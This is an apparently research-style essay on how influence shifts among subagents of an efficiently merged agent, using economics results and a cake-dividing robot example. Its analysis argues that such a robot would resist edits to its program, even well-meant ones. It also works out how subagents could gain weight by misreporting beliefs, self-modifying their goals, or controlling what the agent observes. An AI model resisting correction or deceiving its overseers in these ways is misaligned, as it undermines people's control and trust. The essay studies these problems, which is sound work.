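Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, ask the same question about trading algorithms that make no assumptions about how the world works. These algorithms, called no-regret learners, keep their regret low. A trader's regret is the amount by which the logarithm of its wealth falls short of that of the best fixed investment rule in hindsight. The paper proves that a trader survives if and only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a constant amount. The regret of good no-regret algorithms grows with the logarithm of time, so a Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses, one of them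 true, drives them out because its expected regret is constant.

The Bayesian's advantage disappears if its list of hypotheses leaves out the true one, even if one on the list is very close to it. Its regret then grows in proportion to time, and it eventually loses all its weight to any no-regret learner. Small random errors in its updating have the same effect, even if they are too high as often as too low.

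A merged agent's weights can also be slow to adjust when the world changes. Easley and colleagues show the same weakness in a standard Bayesian, whose regret can grow in proportion to time after a single change in the true distribution. If it rains on 70% of days for 50 days and on 50% of days after that, subagent 2 becomes the better forecaster but needs about 47 days to get back to equal weight. If the first pattern had lasted 500 days, it would have needed about 470. Easley and colleagues suggest altering the Bayesian update so that no hypothesis's probability becomes too small to recover. The same alteration to a merged agent's weights would let a subagent regain weight sooner, but the policy would no longer be efficient by the subagents' initial beliefs. Subagents that foresaw such changes could instead include them in their forecasts.

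### Ties

If two traders have equal indices, the log odds between them have no average drift, but they still fluctuate. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain each day, and one subagent always forecasts 40% while the other always forecasts 60%. Each day moves the log odds up or down by 0.405. After 100 days, there is a 62% chance that one subagent holds more than 90% of the weight, although they forecast equally well. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley prove that when equally patient traders with logarithmic utility tie for the highest index, each trader's share of the wealth comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

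The weights are certain to converge only according to the beliefs of the mixture and the two subagents, and all of those beliefs are wrong here. The mixture assigns probability 1 to rain falling on either 40% or 60% of days in the long run.

When traders have different discount factors and there are at least four possible states, a trader whose beliefs lie between those of the others can tie with them for the highest index and still vanish, even if its beliefs are the correct ones.

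The swings in weight also make the average forecast less accurate. At equal weights, the average of the 40% and 60% forecasts is exactly right. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticizes the standard models because in them the market selects the most accurate agent and so loses the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite biases. The merged agent in the control theorem loses accuracy in a similar way if its subagents share a goal, because it then acts on the weighted average of their forecasts.

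### When the worse forecaster survives

Sandroni's result and Blume and Easley's both depend on traders being able to bet against each other. In one of the survey's examples, there is a single asset to buy. One trader correctly believes that it doubles the money invested each period, and another believes that it triples it. Since they can't bet on the return, the optimist can only save more than the other trader, and with these traders' tastes he does. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% in the first period to 2.5% in the tenth, and tends to zero. If the two could also bet on the asset's return, the optimist could not keep disagreeing for long at so little cost. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper has a more elaborate example in which adding the missing bets reverses the outcome.

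The limit on total supply matters as well, because without it a forecaster's share of consumption need not follow their weight. Suppose the better of the two rain forecasters has logarithmic utility and the other has square-root utility, which flattens out more slowly. If supply grows by more than about 18% a day, the worse forecaster ends up consuming almost everything, even though their weight goes to zero. Extra units are worth so much more to them that the weighted sum is highest when they receive nearly all of the growth.

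The result can also fail without growth under other kinds of preferences. In ordinary expected utility with discounting, one number describes both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Recursive preferences, which are common in finance, have a separate number for each. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) studies two types of agents with such preferences and different beliefs. If their aversion to risk is stronger than their aversion to uneven consumption, then for a broad range of plausible values the agents with less accurate beliefs either come to dominate or coexist with the others. *Heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2009) shows that efficient allocations in such an economy still maximise a weighted sum with shifting weights, but the weights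 no longer have to favour the better forecaster in the long run.

### From traders to subagents

Blume and Easley's theorem requires an efficient allocation rather than a market, so an efficient merger meets its main condition by definition. The one-asset counterexample doesn't apply to the merged agent in the control theorem, because that agent has full memory. It would apply to an agent that had to fix its subagents' shares before the evidence came in.

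The control theorem doesn't cover recursive preferences either, because it requires expected utility. But it doesn't require a discounted sum, so the weights follow the same rule for a wider range of goals than the traders have. The limit on total supply doesn't affect the weights, only what each trader gets.

Traders divide consumption smoothly, but a merged agent often has only a few actions. With logarithmic utility, a trader with a weight of 0.84 gets 84% of the goods. The cake robot gives everything to whichever subagent has a weight above 2/3, and in the rain example subagent 1's average log odds pass the level corresponding to that weight on the ninth day. A worse forecaster could therefore get nothing from the robot long before its weight neared zero.

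The traders in the simple theorem also never learn, which is a poor assumption for a merged agent, because its subagents all condition on the same observations. Subagents that update and allow for each other's views fit the case in which the weights settle. One of them would still lose some weight because they disagree, but mostly in the early stages. Subagents that can't revise their forecasts, such as a fixed alarm reaction to heights, would fit the theorem better. The traders live forever, whereas Critch and Russell's agent stops after a fixed number of steps, so a subagent that never gave probability zero to anything the agent saw will still have some weight when the agent stops.

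Losing all the weight is also less bad for a subagent than for a trader, who ends up with nothing to consume. Subagents often want some of the same things. If the climbing subagent had all the weight, the walker would go up in any weather, but the comfort subagent would still do well on clear days.

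## Does the shift break the agreement or carry it out?

A shift in weights carries out the agreement if the subagents agreed on a policy, as they do in the control theorem. An efficient policy includes a fixed rule for changing the weights after every observation on which the subagents disagreed. Under that rule, a subagent that began the merger with half the weight may have a tenth a year later. It would be right to complain that the merged agent had abandoned the agreement if the subagents had agreed on the weights themselves.

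### Why the merged agent keeps to its plan

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) gives decision theory's usual axiom for testing whether today's best plan is still best tomorrow. For two options f and g and an event E, the agent should prefer f to g after learning E exactly when, before learning it, the agent preferred "f if E happens, otherwise g" to g.

We can apply this test to the robot that divides the cake. Let f be giving Alice the whole cake, g an even split, and E a red cake. Before the robot sees the cake, with equal weights, the plan "Alice if red, otherwise split" is worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob, each by their own beliefs, so it scores 23.5. Always splitting scores 20, so the robot prefers the first plan. If it then sees a red cake and keeps equal weights, giving Alice the cake scores 15 and splitting it scores 20. It has reversed its preference,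 although its plan already covered a red cake. If the weights instead shift to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, it follows its plan.

The moving weights pass the test in general because they come from a single decision problem, the mixture with the hidden variable B. If another continuation scored higher after a red cake, the robot could have improved its original plan by including it. A plan that was best at the start therefore stays best after any observation to which the mixture assigns positive probability.

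A robot that updates its beliefs but not its weights treats B inconsistently. It uses the colour to update its other beliefs but leaves the probability of B at one half, when Bayes' rule requires 0.9. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that an agent that maximises expected utility, with the same utility function before and after a signal, is time consistent if and only if it can be represented as a Bayesian, though perhaps one with a mistaken idea of how the signals arise. This theorem applies to the robot if we treat each way of dividing the cake as a bet on B. For example, giving Alice the cake yields 30 if B = 1 and nothing if B = 2.

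If mistaken beliefs are allowed, the fixed-weight robot can be consistent in only one way, by believing that the cake's colour carries no information about B. But then it would have planned an even split from the beginning, and Alice and Bob would both have rejected that plan in favour of the colour policy. Without that belief, the robot must give up its plan.

The robot can keep its promises without remembering them, because the current weights already include everything about the past that matters to the division of influence. Its best action depends on those weights and on what may still happen, and it can ignore what it would have done after a green cake. Critch remarks that this property of optimal policies can justify calling the sunk-cost fallacy a fallacy.

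### Two cakes

With one cake, the robot acts only once, so it makes no difference whether the weights could move again afterwards. A second cake makes it possible to distinguish keeping the rule that moves the weights from keeping the weights themselves. Alice thinks that each cake has a 90% chance of being red, Bob thinks 10%, and both treat the cakes' colours as independent. Bob therefore remains 90% sure that the second cake will be green even after he has seen a red one. Each person's utility is the sum of what they get from the two cakes, and the weights start equal. The robot sees and divides the first cake before it sees the second.

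One robot keeps moving the weights, a second moves them after the first cake and then freezes them, and a third never moves them and splits both cakes. The first two robots give the first cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, so they differ only in how they divide the second cake.

| Colours, in order | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Second cake, weights keep moving | Second cake, weights frozen |
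|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 81% | 1% | To Alice | To Alice |
| Red, green | 9% | 9% | Half each | To Alice |
| Green, red | 9% | 9% | Half each | To Bob |
| Green, green | 1% | 81% | To Bob | To Bob |

The first cake is worth 27 to Alice under either of the first two robots. If the weights keep moving, she expects 0.81 × 30 + 0.18 × 20 = 27.9 from the second cake, for a total of 54.9. If they freeze, she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it, for a total of 54. If they never move, she gets 40 in total. Bob's totals are the same.

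The difference of 0.9 comes from the two middle rows. Alice and Bob agree that red-green and green-red are equally likely, so in those cases freezing amounts to a fair coin toss for the whole second cake. The toss is worth 15 to each of them on average, while half a cake is worth 20. Both assign an 18% chance to mixed colours, and 18% of 5 is 0.9. Both would therefore choose the first robot at the start. Freezing the weights after the first cake to protect the agreement would replace it with a worse one.

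### Who would want to rewrite the robot?

Suppose the first cake is red. Alice has eaten it, and the weights are now 0.9 for her and 0.1 for Bob. Before the second cake arrives, someone offers to change the robot's program. The table compares four possible programs, and its last column gives each one's value under the robot's objective at that moment, which is 0.9 times Alice's expectation plus 0.1 times Bob's.

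| Program for the second cake | Alice expects | Bob expects | Robot's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 29 | 18 | 27.9 |
| Freeze the weights at 0.9 and 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Reset to equal weights, then let them move | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Always split | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Alice would rather freeze the weights, because then she would get the whole cake even in the 10% case where it is green. Bob would rather return to a fixed even split, which would give him 20 instead of 18, and he would like a reset even more. Both chose the rule before the first cake, and neither would choose it now. But they can't agree on a replacement. The rule maximises a weighted sum with both weights positive, so any program better for one of them is worse for the other. This also follows from Critch's reading of his theorem, that an efficient policy leaves no further bet both parties would want to make.

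Only the robot still ranks the rule first. It thinks the second cake has an 18% chance of being green (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If the cake is green, the weights would return to equality, and splitting it would score 20, while giving it to Alice would score 15. Freezing the weights means ignoring the second cake's colour, so the robot expects to lose 18% of 5, or 0.9, by doing so. It would refuse to freeze them for the same reason that a doctor who is 90% sure of a diagnosis would refuse to commit to ignoring the next test.

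This affects what a merged agent would protect if it or someone else could modify it. An observer who measured the robot's priorities after the first cake would conclude that it cares nine times as much about Alice as about Bob. But the robot's goal is the utility function of the mixture, which counts Alice's utility if her world is the real one and Bob's if his is. The ratio only expresses how likely the robot thinks each case is, so the robot would not try to keep it fixed. It would resist Alice's edit, Bob's edit, and even a well-meant edit intended to stop its values from drifting. To find out whether such an agent still has its original goals, an observer would have to compare its weights with its record of observations.

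That is an inference from the arithmetic, because the robot in Critch's model stands outside the world and has no action that changes its own program. The arithmetic also shows that the robot's resistance can be weak, because a merged agent protects the rule only as strongly as it believes the rule could still matter. Suppose the first two cakes are both red and two more are coming. Alice's weight is now 81/82. Bob can get something only if both remaining cakes are green, in which case the weights return to equality and the robot splits the last one. By its own objective, the robot would lose about 0.1 by freezing the weights, out of a total of about 59. Bob thinks there is an 81% chance that both cakes will be green, so by his estimate he would lose 16.2. If keeping track of Bob's beliefs took even a little effort, the robot would drop him and consider that sensible.

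### What the losing side expects

After the first red cake, Bob's prospects are poor by his own reckoning. He has had no cake and expects 18 from the second. A robot that always split would already have given him 20, and he would be sure of another 20. Desai and colleagues saw that a promise of compromise may persuade parties to build a shared agent, but a party that no longer expects much from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating.

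Desai and colleagues measured the effect in their two runs on the frozen lake, where subagent 1 expects every move to succeed and subagent 2 expects slips. From each position along the robot's two routes, they simulated 100 runs in the world the losing subagent believed in, using the robot's weights at that point, and averaged the rewards. This average estimates the reward that subagent would expect from there if it knew the robot's policy.

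On the first route, where every move succeeded, subagent 2 lost weight from the first step, but its expectations stayed high until the robot turned towards goal 1 in the ninth frame. They then fell sharply. The theorem explains why the drop came so late. Subagent 2 thought that each move had a 20% chance of ending in a slip, which would have given it all the weight. It had little reason to doubt this, since eight successful moves in a row have a 17% chance even on slippery ice. A subagent in this position gets little warning from its own forecasts, because it expects to win until the robot's behaviour changes.

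On the second route, subagent 1's expectations collapsed at once, when the slip took all its weight. The simulations are harder to interpret here because they put the robot back in a world without slips, although subagent 1 had just seen that slips happen. A person in that position might conclude that they had been wrong about the ice, and their disappointment would then come from that mistake rather than from feeling cheated.

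The two curves show that a losing subagent can have a motive to leave, and roughly when that motive arises. They can't show how many would leave, because the simulated subagents couldn't. If they could, the robot would have to give the loser enough weight to keep it from leaving, as in the villages where households could abandon their insurance arrangements. Critch and Russell list parties who keep some control over the agent after its creation as a separate problem for future work.

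### Should the loser be held to the deal?

One reason to hold Bob to the agreement is that, before the first cake, he wanted a robot that neither he nor Alice could change. If the loser could always demand an even split, the robot would split every cake, and Bob would expect 40 instead of 54.9.

Letting only one of them back out would be no better. Suppose there is a single cake, and Bob may insist on a split when it is red but keeps the whole cake when it is green. Alice now expects 18 and Bob 29. An efficient robot would produce exactly this division if Alice's starting weight were between 1/19 and 2/11. Bob's right to reconsider is therefore worth as much to him as a much larger starting weight, and Alice never agreed to give him that.

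Mark Machina published a family version of this problem in 1989, which Hayashi (2011) retells in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy to give it to either, but she prefers tossing a fair coin to choosing. Benjamin gets her to confirm in writing that she prefers a toss to giving the treat to Abigail. When he loses the toss, he shows her the paper and demands a second toss. She replies, "You had your chance!" Hayashi points out that if she gave in, Abigail's chance of the treat would have been 1/4 from the start and Benjamin's 3/4, which is unfair by any standard that applied before the toss.

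The mother has to refer to the past to justify her refusal, because she prefers tossing a coin as strongly after the toss as before it. The robot is in a better position because it can refuse Bob's request for a reset by pointing to its present weights, under which the reset scores 27 and the rule 27.9. But if Bob asks why he counts for only a tenth, the robot has to refer to the past too.

Hayashi thinks a past agreement is not enough to justify carrying out a plan. If it is the only reason, he argues, those who carry out the plan are no more than a "slave" of the past. He wants an ethical reason, grounded in welfare, for giving people what they are owed. His proposal separates the form of a judgement from the weights in it. Later judgements must agree with earlier ones and must themselves satisfy every principle that the first one satisfied. The weights may depend on what has happened and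 on what could have happened but didn't. The merged agent fits this description. After the cake turns out to be red, it still adds up each person's expected utility, judged by that person's own beliefs, and Bob's weight is small because he would have had the large one if the cake had been green.

Ignoring the past can also be unfair. A planner who did so would hand Bertha's savings to her twin sister. Hayashi makes a similar point with Aesop's fable of the Ant and the Grasshopper. If someone wants the two to share the Ant's savings equally in winter, and their judgements agree over time, they must already have approved in summer of a plan that gives the Grasshopper more overall. Giving a losing subagent an equal share whenever it falls behind is unfair in the same way to the subagents that won.

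Some people would still want the merged agent to help whoever is worse off now, whatever the reason. *Time-consistent fair social choice* (Miyagishima 2023) shows that, even among equally patient people, a requirement to reduce inequality regardless of the past is incompatible with satisfying both time consistency and the Pareto principle. An agent that met this requirement would sometimes have to abandon its plans or override a preference that everyone shared.

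Subagents can arrange some compensation in advance, however. After one red cake and one green one, the weights are equal again, but Alice has had one and a half cakes and Bob half of one. The rule ignores this difference, because the weights depend only on who predicted well. For equally patient members and no uncertainty, Hayashi proves that a consistent group judgement can ignore what members have already received only if it just adds up their weighted utilities. If it also favours equality, the weight of those who have received more must fall. Subagents who wanted this would have to choose such a judgement at the start.

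The case against holding the loser to the deal is strongest when the agreement itself was defective. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch presented his theorem as a description of a conflict between cooperation and fairness, not as advice. Efficient plans make cooperation more likely because they are more likely to beat what each party could get without a deal. But they do this partly by letting people bet on beliefs that may be false. Critch imagined agreeing to record the interview with a service he wrongly trusted to protect his privacy, while Filan knew it wouldn't. He would have agreed because of his false belief and then been harmed by it. An agent that runs for years settles a small bet of this kind at every step. Critch thought the most likely harm from his work, though still improbable, was that someone would simply run the formula and leave people who had signed up eagerly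 badly off.

A party who loses this way could object that the other side withheld information. The control theorem rules this out by assuming that the parties have finished learning from each other. If Alice had already seen the cake when she proposed the colour policy, Bob would have lost because she kept quiet, and few people would think the deal bound him. Critch wants people who share control of an AI system to also have ways of sharing information, so that they start from the same facts.

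The loser could also object that the two sides had misunderstood each other. In Critch's experience, when people who seem to disagree persistently keep talking, it always turns out that they were confused about what they disagreed on. They may have used a word in different senses. If Alice and Bob bet on whether a cake is red, and only Alice would call an orange cake red, they haven't agreed on what would settle the bet.

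People also change their minds just by thinking. Bob might realise, the day after the agreement, that he had no good reason to be so sure of green. The rule would still judge him by the forecast he brought to the agreement. The framework treats people as perfect Bayesians, who never revise a belief just by reflecting on it, and Critch regards this as a major shortcoming.

Filan answered by pointing to the stock market, where people with different beliefs trade all the time, the better informed tend to gain, and the institution survives. Critch agreed that it survives but doubted that people accept it as readily as Filan supposed, citing the Occupy Wall Street protests against the concentration of wealth. Filan added that someone who knows little about individual companies can buy a fund that holds the whole market. Similarly, if a subagent's forecasts always equal the weighted average of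 all the subagents' forecasts, including its own, its weight never changes, whatever the merged agent observes. Bob risked becoming the loser because he was sure of himself, which was also why the bet appealed to him.

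## Can a subagent gain weight by misreporting its beliefs or steering what the agent observes?

The control theorem assumes the subagents' priors are known. In practice, a merged agent would probably have to ask each subagent what it believes, and the answer affects how much that subagent gets. A subagent may also be able to influence what the agent observes, and observations change the weights.

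### A profitable lie

Suppose Alice thinks the cake is 75% likely to be red and Bob thinks 40%. They start with equal weights, and as before, each values getting no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. After seeing the colour, the robot gives someone the whole cake only if that person's weight is above 2/3.

If both report their beliefs honestly, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.40), or about 0.65. That isn't quite enough for her to get the whole cake, so the robot cuts it in half. A green cake lowers her weight to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.60), or about 0.29, and Bob gets all of it. Half a cake gives Alice a utility of 20, so her expected utility is 0.75 × 20 = 15.

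If she claims to be 81% sure of red, a red cake raises her weight to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.40), or 0.669. She now gets the whole red cake, and Bob still gets a green one. By her true beliefs, this is worth 0.75 × 30 = 22.5. The table covers every claim she could make and values each result by her and Bob's true beliefs.

| Alice's claim for red | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
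| Below 20% | To Bob | Half each | 5 | 24 |
| 20% to 70% | Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| 70% to 80% (honest) | Half each | To Bob | 15 | 26 |
| Above 80% | To Alice | To Bob | 22.5 | 18 |

Honesty produces the largest total, 41, which is why the robot chooses that plan at equal weights. Alice gains 7.5 from the lie and Bob loses 8. The lie works because extra weight helps Alice only if it takes her past a threshold. After a green cake, an honest Alice has a weight of 0.29 and gets nothing, since she needs a third to get half the cake. By exaggerating, she trades some of that useless weight for a little more after a red cake, which is enough to take her past a threshold.

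She has to know how likely Bob thinks red is to lie well. If Bob had thought red 60% likely, honest reports would have led the robot to split every cake, which is worth 20 to her. If she had claimed 81%, she would have lost her half of a green cake and ended up with 15.

In the original example, where Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green, the best lie is to sound less certain. If Alice claims 50%, she still gets the whole cake if it is red. If it is green, her weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, which is enough to get her half. Bob can do the same. Each cell gives Alice's expectation and then Bob's.

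| | Bob honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice claims 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Alice does better by claiming 50% whichever of the two reports Bob makes, and the same is true of Bob. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both claim 50%, the robot splits every cake, and the bet that made shifting weights attractive disappears.

### What Critch left unsolved

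Critch's 2017 paper ends with six open problems, in what he judged to be increasing order of difficulty. The fifth is incentive compatibility, which means making honesty in everyone's interest. He suspected that players would misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the robot's decisions affect them. For example, Bob could claim that going without cake will make him ill next year. The robot judges Bob's prospects by the beliefs he reports, and if it stops observing before next year, nothing it sees can count against him.

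Players could also exaggerate what they would get without a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob hold their original beliefs and neither would get any cake without the robot, but Alice persuades Bob that she has another offer worth 28. The colour policy gives her only 27. To keep her at the smallest loss to himself, Bob would toss a fair coin between the colour policy and a plan that also gives her half of a green cake. She then expects 28, and Bob's expected value falls from 27 to 22.5.

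Critch's idea that Alice might give up some weight in exchange for Bob's information raises a similar difficulty. Suppose Bob has evidence that would convince Alice that the cake is 90% likely to be green. If he keeps quiet, he expects 27 from the colour policy. If he tells her, they agree about the colour, so with equal weights the robot splits the cake and he expects 20. He would want another 7 to make up the difference. The robot could provide this by giving him the whole cake 70% of the time and splitting it otherwise, which leaves Alice with 6. Once convinced, she would prefer this to the colour policy, which she would value at 3. But before she hears the evidence, she values the colour policy at 27 and sees no reason to give up any weight.

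Critch suggested that each player could state their belief as a function of the other's, so that the machine could look for a pair of beliefs that fits both statements. There may be several such pairs, and he had no method for choosing among them.

### Rules under which nobody gains by lying

*Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2020) examines which group decision rules never give anyone a reason to misreport. Each member reports probabilities and tastes, and the rule returns a plan that fixes an outcome for every state of the world. If everyone has the same favourite plan, the rule must pick it. The paper proves that under these conditions, the outcome in every state must be some member's favourite. Reported beliefs can affect who decides in which state, but only in a few ways.

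One permitted rule is a swap. By default, Bob decides about a red cake and Alice about a green one, and they trade places if Alice thinks red more likely and Bob thinks green more likely. With their original beliefs, this produces the colour policy, and neither can gain by lying. But the rule can never split a cake, because whoever decides prefers a whole cake to half. If both thought red 60% likely, they would keep the default, which is worth 12 to Alice and 18 to Bob, while an even split would be worth 20 to each.

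That loss is typical. Bahel and Sprumont show that any rule that is both proof against lying and Pareto optimal ex ante lets one member decide everything. So if an efficient merger gives weight to two subagents, there are some beliefs and tastes for which one of them can gain by lying. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the cake example, because it rules out side payments and allows members to have any tastes, whereas everyone knows that Alice wants more cake for herself. But the arithmetic in that example shows the incentive to lie directly.

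Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, also require that honesty be easy to recognise as the best choice. The worst possible result of being honest must be at least as good as the best possible result of any lie. Only rules with a dictator meet this requirement. Even the swap fails it when members don't know each other's tastes, because someone who gives up a state can't tell what the other member will do with it.

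### Paying for accurate forecasts

Bahel and Sprumont allow no payments. If payments are possible, a proper scoring rule can pay a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome, so that an honest forecast has the highest expected payment. One such score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In the control theorem, the log odds between two subagents grow by the difference in their logarithmic scores. In the first example, claiming 81% instead of 75% lowers Alice's expected change in log odds from 0.253 to 0.242. Repeated over 100 cakes, the lie would typically leave her odds at about a third of what they would be if she were honest. The rule therefore penalises false forecasts in the long run. But Alice wants cake rather than log odds, and with a single cake she gets more by lying.

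A separate payment could offset what Alice gains by exaggerating. Suppose the robot also pays her k minus k times the squared gap between her claim and the outcome, counting red as 1 and green as 0. A claim that differs from her belief by d then costs her k × d² on average. If she believes 75%, claiming just over 80% gains her 7.5 and differs from her belief by 0.05, so k has to be at least 3,000, a hundred times the value of a whole cake. If she believed 79%, she would need to exaggerate by only one point, and k would have to be at least 79,000.

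*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) proves that this problem is general. Its example is a city that asks experts about flood risk, some of whom would profit from new barriers. If the decision depends on the forecasts at all, no finite budget guarantees the decision that honest forecasts would have produced. The possible error is at least proportional to the experts' total stake divided by the budget, and it grows with the sensitivity of the decision to the forecasts. The paper also gives a payment rule that concentrates rewards where the decision is most sensitive. This rule comes close to the limit for a family of decision rules without sudden jumps. The cake robot is a hard case because a tiny change in a claim can move half a cake. A merged agent may also have no separate budget, and if it rewards Alice with cake, it changes the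 division that the weights were meant to settle.

Wagering mechanisms let forecasters stake something on their forecasts. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, use one to combine forecasts from several language models. Each model reports a forecast and a wager, and the combined forecast is an average weighted by the wagers. Once the outcome is known, each model receives

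wager × (its own score − a benchmark based on the other models − c × wager),

where c is a constant. The model can't affect the benchmark, so an honest forecast is best for it whatever the others do. Its best wager is its expected advantage over the benchmark divided by 2c, or nothing if it expects to do worse than the others. The mechanism can run at a loss, which an outsider has to cover, but the loss has a fixed upper limit.

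In one test, Luo and colleagues ran eight copies of the same model on medical research questions and gave only one copy the relevant abstract. A plain average of the forecasts was right 67% of the time and the wager-weighted average 87%, about as accurate as always using the informed copy's forecast. On medical exam questions, four different small models reached 81% with wagers, compared with 76% for a plain average and 80% for the best single model. These runs show that models can learn to recognize when they are better informed than the others. They don't test the honesty guarantee, because the experimenters froze the models and trained only the small networks that set their wagers.

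The guarantee also assumes that each model maximizes only its payout. Alice cares about what the robot does, and a large wager would give her influence over a shared forecast and so over what happens to the cake. A more fundamental problem is that the mechanism pools forecasts rather than goals. A scoring rule compares a report with an outcome, and no outcome reveals how much half a cake is worth to Alice.

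### Lying about goals

Ngo and his readers discussed whether merging agents could verify each other's goals instead. One reader described a procedure in which agent A agrees to a replacement that it builds jointly with agent B, so that B can see exactly what program the replacement runs. A then shuts down and hands over its resources. Ngo replied that this helps only if the goals are explicit in the program, and that B would learn nothing about them by inspecting a neural network nobody can interpret.

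He also pointed out that an agent could make its lie true. It might claim that it gets very angry without cake, then modify itself so that it does, and the joint construction would verify the anger as genuine. In the cake example, suppose Alice keeps her original beliefs but changes her utility for no cake from 0 to −80. After a green cake, giving it all to Bob scores 0.1 × (−80) + 0.9 × 30 = 19, less than the 20 for a split. The robot therefore gives her half instead of nothing, and because she never goes without cake, she never experiences the anger. Scaling both utility functions to run from 0 to 1 would prevent this particular trick.

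The reader suggested basing the merger on each side's original goals, which a very capable AI might reconstruct from historical records and from how the other was trained. Ngo doubted this, because agents that get better at detecting deception also get better at deceiving. An agent's behaviour when it was less intelligent is also weak evidence, since it is hard to tell a sincere change of goals from better concealment. In another reply, a commenter suggested that AIs might learn to reveal their internals verifiably if the other side does the same. The commenter compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union leaving some of each other's spies in place, because a spy could report that an apparent attack was a false alarm.

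If such verification works, it removes the problem of lying about present goals, but it would also have to cover the past to catch an agent that changed itself before the inspection. Critch and Russell hoped that future bargaining models would allow for partial transparency, since people and institutions can sometimes detect each other's intentions.

### Evidence worth paying for

Now suppose everyone honestly reports their original beliefs. If the robot can't see the cake, its best plan at equal weights is to split it, which scores 20. Seeing the colour raises the score to 27, so the robot would give up as many as 7 points to look, and Alice and Bob would each agree to this beforehand. A sole owner would not give up any points to look.

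Looking is valuable only because the two people disagree. If each were just 80% sure of their own colour, looking would be worth 4, and at 2/3 or below it would be worth nothing. Better sensors are worth more. A camera that misreads the colour one time in ten would reduce the value from 7 to 4.6, because Alice would then expect a red reading only 82% of the time.

In the imaginary mixture, the robot is trying to find out whether B is 1 or 2. It maximises expected utility with a single prior, so it never expects to lose by looking when looking is free. An onlooker who thought the two colours equally likely would disagree, because they would value the colour policy at only 15 to each party. In their view, the robot would be giving something up for the chance to make both parties worse off.

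### Who holds the camera

Under an efficient policy, both subagents accept in advance how the agent will choose what to observe. A subagent that controlled perception on its own could choose observations that favour it. In Critch's first version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree about how the robot's sensors will perceive the cake, with Alice expecting a red tint, so anyone who controlled the lighting could determine whose prediction came true.

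Alice can gain even if every observation is genuine and the robot updates the weights correctly. In the earlier example, the robot inspects the icing and then the sponge, and Alice gives each a 60% chance of being red while Bob gives each 40%. If the robot always inspects both, each person expects 20.4. Now suppose Alice operates the camera and can stop after the icing. If the icing is red, she continues, because a red sponge would get her the whole cake and a green one would still leave her half. If the icing is green, she stops, because her weight of 0.4 is still enough for an even split and a green sponge would leave her with nothing. She now expects 0.6 × 26 + 0.4 × 20 = 23.6, and Bob expects 16.8.

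The subagents could prevent this by agreeing in advance that the robot will treat an uninspected sponge as green. After green icing, Alice would then expect 12 if she looked and nothing if she didn't, so she would look. The drawback is that she would lose the cake if the camera broke by accident.

It is easier to counter Alice when she hides evidence she has already seen. If she photographs the original cake and passes on only pictures of red cakes, a robot that ignores missing pictures will split every green cake, which gives her 29 and Bob 18. A robot that knows she always takes a picture can infer that the cake is green when no picture arrives, so it follows the colour policy again.

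A subagent might also change what it made a forecast about. The control theorem correctly accounts for changes made by the merged agent, because it uses the probability of each observation given the agent's own actions. If the robot paints the cake red, Alice and Bob both expect to see red, and the weights don't change. But if Alice secretly paints it, the robot records a success for her forecast.

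Wüthrich and colleagues describe related work on forecasters who can influence what they predict, such as an employee who forecasts that a software product will be late and then sabotages it. According to their summary, Shi and colleagues showed in 2009 that with n forecasters, removing every incentive for such harmful acts can cost up to n times as much as it would if none of them could influence the event.

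## Do the parts of one mind hold separate beliefs that could move their weights?

Observations shift weight between subagents only if the subagents still give them different probabilities after learning all they can from each other. Two merging companies can easily meet that condition, but two drives in one head may not, because they share a body and a past.

### One pair of eyes

The walker's climbing and comfort subagents share eyes and memories. If they also started with the same prior, they would agree on the chance of rain every morning, and the likelihood ratio between them would always be 1.

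Perhaps the subagents don't share all their evidence, and one notices the wind while the other notices an aching knee. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if their evidence differs. A posterior is the probability someone holds after taking their evidence into account.

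For the proof, suppose it is common knowledge that the climbing subagent gives rain probability q₁ and the comfort subagent gives it q₂. Sort all the states of the world that fit what is common knowledge by what the climbing subagent would have noticed in each. In every group, the climbing subagent's probability of rain must be q₁, or q₁ would not be common knowledge. So the probability of rain over all the groups together is also q₁. Sorting the same states by what the comfort subagent would have noticed gives q₂. A shared prior gives the whole set only one probability of rain, so q₁ = q₂.

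For example, suppose both subagents start by putting the chance of a wet day at 50%. A west wind is three times as likely on a dry day as on a wet one, and an aching knee is three times as likely on a wet day as on a dry one. The climbing subagent notices only the wind and lowers its estimate to 25%, while the comfort subagent notices only the knee and raises its estimate to 75%. If each knows what the other pays attention to and hears its estimate, each can work out what the other noticed and return to 50%. Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?*, as quoted on the economics site Econlib, calls another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

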